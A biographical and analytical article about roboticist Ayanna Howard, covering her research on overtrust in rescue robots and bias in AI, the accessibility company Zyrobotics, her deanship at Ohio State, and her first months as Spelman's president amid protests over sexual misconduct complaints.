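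In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people under various conditions with a physical robot and a real smoke alarm, and 95.28% followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit. This similarly high rate makes it unlikely that the 2016 result was a fluke of a small sample. It doesn't answer the objection about the setting, because these people had also come for an experiment with a robot.

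*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality test designed to address this problem. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they may leave the robot and use any exit at any time. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. If people still follow the robot past nearby exits, it is very unlikely to be because they think the rules require it. The paper does not give the share of participants who followed the robot.

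Two papers from 2025 point to the same tendency outside emergencies. In *Who Should I Believe?*, a healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered, and many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. This was true whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* adds that people may trust a robot that pays attention to them even when it is wrong.

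People don't always defer to robots, though. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, nobody who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. Mine rescuers in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* wanted to see trials first, and one rejected even a 1% failure rate. But these findings come from what people said about robots, and the 2016 volunteers might have said much the same before the alarm went off.

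Overtrust in robots looks real, and the 2016 experiment was an early and vivid demonstration of it. The 100% figure is probably due partly to the laboratory setting.

### From overtrust to bias

The researchers had wanted to know whether people would trust a rescue robot at all, but after the 2016 result they needed to find out how to stop people from trusting one too much. Howard said that robots should be "designed to mitigate that trust when trust is detrimental to the human".

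Howard and Wagner returned to the question in children's healthcare, working with Jason Borenstein, an ethicist at Georgia Tech. They surveyed parents of children with movement disorders about robotic exoskeletons, wearable frames that help a person move. The children's average age was nine. According to Wagner's summary, 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run with the device, and 62% would typically trust the child to handle risky situations. The parents were answering a hypothetical question, but their answers suggest that parents could expect more of such a device than its makers intended.

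If people defer to machines even when the machines are visibly wrong, hidden errors such as bias are worse. In *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations*, Howard and Borenstein (2017) started from reported cases in which search engines showed advertisements for well-paid technical jobs to men but not women, or returned arrest photographs for the phrase "black teenagers". They argued that learning programs pick up prejudice from the data people produce, then reinforce it by presenting it as a general truth.

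The paper applies this to a robot peacekeeper, a self-driving car and a medical robot, and reviews ways to reduce the problem. Extending the concern from search engines to robots matters because a robot acts on its errors. For instance, a peacekeeping robot that had learned from skewed arrest records might treat an innocent person as a threat. In 2017 this was more a warning about future designs than a report of harm robots had already done.

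Howard brought bias and overtrust together in her keynote at the 2020 Human-Robot Interaction conference. Robohub lists the bias paper and two papers on overtrust for the talk. In November 2020 she returned to bias in *Robots are not immune to bias and injustice*, a *Science Robotics* article written with Stanford roboticist Monroe Kennedy III. Howard and Kennedy (2020) argued that the social categories people apply to each other also shape how they deal with robots, so roboticists can't treat racial injustice as outside their field.

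Her audiobook *Sex, Race, and Robots* (2020), published by Audible, took these arguments to a general audience. In an interview about it with The Robot Report, she made three main criticisms:

- **Voices:** people feel a "disconnect" when a digital assistant sounds male, and are comfortable with a female one that "won't bark back". Howard worried that this could reinforce the expectation that women should be subservient.
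- **Standards of beauty:** human judges now choose pageant winners who would have had no chance 50 years ago, while AI judges still apply traditional ideals.
- **Robot bodies:** she asked why Pepper, a humanoid service robot from SoftBank, is "curvy". A designer who wants a robot to look harmless can easily end up making it look servile.

The point about beauty contests follows directly from the 2017 paper, because a program trained on old pictures will tend to reproduce old tastes. The claim about voices is more speculative, and Howard presented it as a worry, not a measured result. She was optimistic about the remedy, saying that with understanding "we can retrain ourselves and AI".

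### Honors, 2005 to 2020

Howard received an early career award in robotics and automation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2005. By 2016 she was a full professor and held the Linda J. and Mark C. Smith Chair in Bioengineering.

In 2014 the Anita Borg Institute, which supports women in computing, gave Howard its A. Richard Newton Educator Award for her teaching. In 2016 the Computing Research Association gave her its A. Nico Habermann Award, which honors work to bring underrepresented groups into computing research.

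## Company founder, school chair, dean and college president (2013 to 2026)

Many children with cerebral palsy can't easily use a tablet, because pinching and swiping require fine finger control. Howard's lab built therapy games for these children, and she also worked on tablet access with her doctoral student Hae Won Park. Their first device, Access4Kids, had three pressure sensors that a child could wear on the forearm or rest on the arm of a wheelchair. According to Georgia Tech's *Device Helps Children with Disabilities Access Tablets* (2012), the child hit or swiped the sensors with a fist, and the device turned these movements into touch commands. "We can't keep it in the lab," Howard said, and in September 2013 she launched the company Zyrobotics.

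### Zyrobotics

The company's first technology, TabAccess, connects a tablet to whatever switch a child can already operate, such as a large button or a joystick. It began as a glove. The Georgia Research Alliance, which backed the company, explains in *Kids with disabilities access tech tools, thanks to Zyrobotics* that the glove required changes to the apps' code, which was easy at a camp run by engineers but not in everyday life. After testing with users, the team replaced the glove with a small Bluetooth cylinder that has several ports for switches.

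Suppose a player has to swipe right to move a robot in a coding game. A child who can't swipe presses a button plugged into TabAccess instead. TabAccess sends the signal to the tablet, and the game registers it as a tap that moves the robot.

This works only if the app accepts such input, and in 2013 hardly any did. *A Plush Switch for Accessing Tablet-Based Applications for Children*, which describes a soft-toy version of the device, puts the share at less than 0.02% of 475,000 iPad apps, or fewer than 95. A better switch alone would have left children with very few apps to use, so it made sense for Zyrobotics to develop its own apps too.

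Georgia Tech reported in December 2012 that Howard was working on TabAccess, then meant for adults. The 2013 summer camp to which GRA traces the invention therefore can't have been its start, though it may well have shaped the product. Georgia Tech's *Opportunities for Impact* (2019) credits Park's doctoral research and says Park was then deciding between a university career and industry.

Much of the early money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its I-Corps program, which trains researchers to test demand for their products, supported Howard and Park's interviews with potential users. The company won its first NSF small-business grant in 2015. Georgia Tech's *Zyrobotics wins $750K National Science Foundation grant* (2016) reports a second, larger one for accessible K-12 math apps. Microsoft later chose Zyrobotics as the first grantee of its AI for Accessibility program, according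 to Chisholm's *Announcing the first AI for Accessibility grantee*. That grant supported interactive science books that use speech recognition to assess a child's reading.

I-Corps also advised Howard to hire an outside chief executive. In a talk reported by Vanderbilt University (2017), she explained why she was the wrong person to run the company: "I am too attached to the technology because I designed all the tech." She served as chief technology officer instead.

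By October 2019 Zyrobotics had five products, over 600,000 downloads and about 80 distributors that used its products in clinics and schools or passed them on. Howard's own workshops had reached perhaps 20 children in a good year. Downloads are a weak measure of success, though, because one child can account for several and the total doesn't show how many users had a disability or learned anything.

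Zyrobotics became a nonprofit in 2020. It is unclear whether it still operates. Motorola Solutions' current biography of Howard says she "was" the founder and board president of Zyrobotics, but describes the organization's work in the present tense. Brown University's *Ayanna MacCalla Howard* uses the past tense for both. Spelman still called Zyrobotics a company in June 2026.

### School chair at Georgia Tech

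From January 2018 Howard also chaired the School of Interactive Computing in Georgia Tech's College of Computing, which covers fields such as human-computer interaction, robotics and AI. She had already directed Georgia Tech's robotics doctoral program and been associate chair for faculty development in electrical and computer engineering. Her lab produced more than 250 publications and brought in $8.5 million in research funding, according to Ohio State University's *Ayanna Howard named next dean of College of Engineering* (2020).

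### Dean of engineering at Ohio State

Ohio State announced Howard's appointment as dean of its College of Engineering on 30 November 2020, and she started on 1 March 2021. She was the first woman to lead the college. Only 17% of engineering deans and directors in the country were women at the time. She also became a tenured professor of electrical and computer engineering, with a joint appointment in computer science.

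The job was much bigger than running a school. In 2020 the college had more than 10,000 students and 950 faculty, research scientists and staff, and its research program cost $150 million a year. U.S. News & World Report ranked its undergraduate program 15th among public universities. The college had grown for a decade under Howard's predecessor, David Williams, and the university was already investing heavily in materials research and a new innovation district.

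Howard told The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, that she wanted engineers to be able to have a social impact in their careers. The same article quotes Kavya Narayanan, a biomedical engineering student who had found only men in her first engineering lecture. Narayanan saw Howard as a role model, but also said that some departments still lacked a balance of men and women among their faculty, the people students go to for help. A new dean can't change that quickly, because professors stay for decades.

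Howard continued to see herself mainly as an engineer. When asked to introduce herself on *Data of Our Lives*, an episode of the podcast Embedded, she gave her title and then said she was "defined by the things that I build, which is robots".

The main assessment of her five years comes from Trevor Brown, the interim provost, who wrote to colleagues on the day Spelman announced her move. *College of Engineering leadership announcement* credits her tenure with three NSF-funded research institutes, five faculty elected to the National Academy of Engineering, record student retention and better finances. Farewell letters are usually true, but they leave out the bad parts and are generous with credit.

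The AI-EDGE institute studies AI for communication networks, the ICICLE institute builds shared computing tools for AI, and the Imageomics institute uses machine learning to extract biological traits from pictures of animals and plants. NSF announced the first two in July 2021, less than five months after Howard arrived. Reviewing a proposal typically takes about six months, and multi-university proposals take months to write, so the AI-EDGE and ICICLE proposals were almost certainly finished before she started.

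Imageomics followed in September 2021, so its proposal may date from around the time she arrived, but the planning must have begun earlier. Brown writes only that the college launched the institutes "during" her tenure, which is accurate. Howard deserves some credit if they ran well under her, but probably very little for winning them.

The academy elected two professors in 2023 and three in 2024, a university record for a single year. Existing members elect new ones, usually for achievements over a long career, so most of the work behind these elections must date from before 2021. A dean can help by encouraging nominations and recruiting strong candidates. Brown doesn't say how much of this Howard did.

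Brown says that first-year retention reached a record high and the six-year graduation rate improved, but gives no numbers for either. Retention is the fairer test of Howard's work as dean, because every class that entered from autumn 2021 onward spent its first year under her. Even so, tighter admissions or the end of pandemic disruption could also explain the record. The graduation rate reflects her work less, because the latest class to have been enrolled for six full years by June 2026 started in 2020, before she was dean.

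Brown says the college "significantly improved its financial position" and strengthened its fundraising. Without budget figures from 2021 and 2026, it's impossible to tell whether this means the college closed a deficit, increased its reserves or had more students paying tuition.

The letter is evidence that the college did well while Howard ran it and that her superiors were happy with her, but she had the least to do with the most impressive items on the list.

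### Boards, advisory roles and honors

In May 2019, Howard joined the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other organizations working on AI. In *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019), the Partnership said it hoped she and another new director would help it support AI that benefits "as many people as possible". In April 2022, the US Department of Commerce named her to the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. She also co-founded Black in Robotics, which works to increase Black representation in the profession. Her term as a trustee of Brown University runs until 2028.

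She sits on the corporate boards of Autodesk, which makes design software, and Motorola Solutions, which sells radios and security cameras to police forces, schools and businesses. One biography in Autodesk's *Executive Bios* is out of date and still lists her as a dean and the chief technology officer of Zyrobotics.

In 2021 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Howard its Athena Lecturer Award, which honors outstanding women researchers. The association cited her work on accessible human-robot systems and AI, and her efforts to broaden participation in computing. According to Spelman College, she has also been elected to the National Academy of Inventors, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

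### Appointment at Spelman

Spelman's trustees announced on 5 June 2026 that Howard would become the college's 12th president. Helene Gayle, president for two years, had stepped down in 2024 after a month's personal leave, according to WABE's *Spelman College names 12th president in HBCU's 145-year history* (HBCU means historically Black college or university). Rosalind Brewer, a Spelman graduate and former chief executive of Walgreens Boots Alliance, then served as interim president.

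The chair of the trustees, Lovette Russell, said the board had wanted someone who would "honor Spelman's legacy while boldly advancing our future". More specifically, the announcement said Howard could help prepare Black women to lead in a rapidly changing world. Spelman is a liberal arts college with about 2,700 students, roughly a quarter as many as Ohio State's engineering college had in 2020. But it also produces more Black women who go on to earn doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other college in the country, which makes the choice of a roboticist less surprising.

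### What she said about AI and science in 2026

In an interview before she took office, Howard said too few kinds of people decide how AI is used. "You don't have people asking the right questions in the rooms," she told Dalton (2026) in *Spelman’s new president has some thoughts on AI*. Her example was campus security, where some cameras use facial recognition that has wrongly identified Black and brown people as criminal suspects. She wanted someone in the room who would ask how to use the technology without making things worse for those communities.

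The argument continues her earlier work on bias, and it's plausible that people who expect to be misidentified will ask about it sooner. But a college also needs error rates for different groups, measured under the conditions on its own campus, and someone with the authority to turn the system off. Howard has some influence here as a director of Motorola Solutions, which sells security cameras, but she also has a financial interest in the company.

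She wanted Spelman students to learn to build AI tools as well as use them, and to be able to conclude that "maybe we shouldn't do this".

Howard's book *Rebooting the Machines* came out on 10 November 2026, and her website says her proceeds go to scholarships for Spelman students. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley (2026), she argues that AI has no moral center of its own and that most of its developers aren't trained in ethics, so the public has to decide which values it wants and make sure developers build them in. The description calls her a longtime optimist who now believes AI is tipping toward the "dystopic". She was more confident in her 2020 audiobook that people could retrain both themselves and AI.

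This proposal is hard to apply because members of the public disagree about values, so a developer has to choose whose values to follow. Later that month, Howard discussed the ethics of drones, robots and other machines on national television, in PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026).

Howard told Scientific American that American research was still advancing, but not accelerating as it used to. She said the country wasn't doing enough basic science, and that scientists should explain the impact their research will have even if it is 50 years away. Better explanations might well win public support. But nobody can reliably predict what basic research will lead to, so scientists who follow this advice too eagerly will end up promising things they can't deliver. She also recommended explaining old research that proved useful decades later, which is safer.

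### Protests over sexual misconduct complaints

A sexual assault allegation dominated Howard's first semester at Spelman. In October 2026 a Spelman student alleged on social media that a student at Morehouse, the neighboring men's college, had sexually assaulted her. She said she had received little support after complaining to the Atlanta police and to Spelman's Title IX office, which handles sex discrimination complaints under federal law. Burt-Murray, Johnson and Thigpen (2026) report in *Morehouse College Assault Allegations Spark Spelman Student Protest* that Spelman, Morehouse and the Morehouse School of Medicine responded in a joint statement that they took all reports seriously and that sexual misconduct, online harassment and cyberbullying had no place on their campuses.

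Some students felt the statement missed the point, and on 20 October they held a sit-in at the library the colleges share. Hundreds later attended a town hall at Spelman, where dozens described being assaulted while enrolled at one of the two colleges. Armesto and Brooke Leigh Howard (2026), who reported these accounts in *Morehouse, Spelman face student scrutiny after sexual assault complaint*, could not independently verify them. Students said staff had dismissed their complaints or told them the college couldn't act without an official report. They asked for mandatory seminars on preventing sexual violence.

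Both colleges said they took reports seriously and were working to make students more confident that complaints would be resolved fairly. Morehouse added that privacy rules prevented it from discussing individual cases. Those rules do limit what a college can disclose, but as a result students can't see whether it has acted on a complaint.

On 10 November a student confronted Howard at a campus signing for Howard's new book and posted the video. The student said that Howard had not come to "a single meeting" about sexual assault, according to Johnson (2026), in *Spelman Students Confront President Over Sexual Assault*. When a woman in the room asked if the student had tried to schedule a meeting with Howard, the student replied that there had already been several events and Howard had missed them all.

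Later that month, in a case separate from the October allegation, Morehouse police arrested a student on a rape charge after a Spelman student accused him of assaulting her in his off-campus apartment. Taylor (2026), in *Morehouse, Spelman Students Pursue Change After Alleged Assaults*, quotes a Morehouse student who thought his college did too little to teach men what sexual assault is. Morehouse then announced a policy review and a task force.

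*Spelman vows to take action after sexual misconduct allegations* (Armesto, 2026) describes Howard's public response, a video on 2 December in which she promised an independent review of Spelman's sexual misconduct policies. Spelman also withdrew the joint statement and replaced it with its own. "We heard you clearly that its impact was harmful," she said.

The most concrete change concerns campus bans. When Spelman bans a Morehouse student during an investigation, Morehouse has been banning a Spelman student in return. Some Spelman students call this retaliation, and it could easily discourage people from reporting an assault. Howard said Morehouse had agreed to review the practice. Morehouse's statement said more generally that leaders of both colleges had met, and would continue to meet, to discuss improving their policies.

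Howard said she had spent recent weeks meeting campus leaders at both colleges to push for accountability, but this doesn't address the complaint that she had stayed away from the students' own meetings. She had been president for only about two months when the first allegation became public, and students described the problem as very old. By 5 December, the only completed measure was the withdrawal of the joint statement. Howard promised to publish a full action plan by 12 December so that students could hold her and Spelman's other leaders to it.
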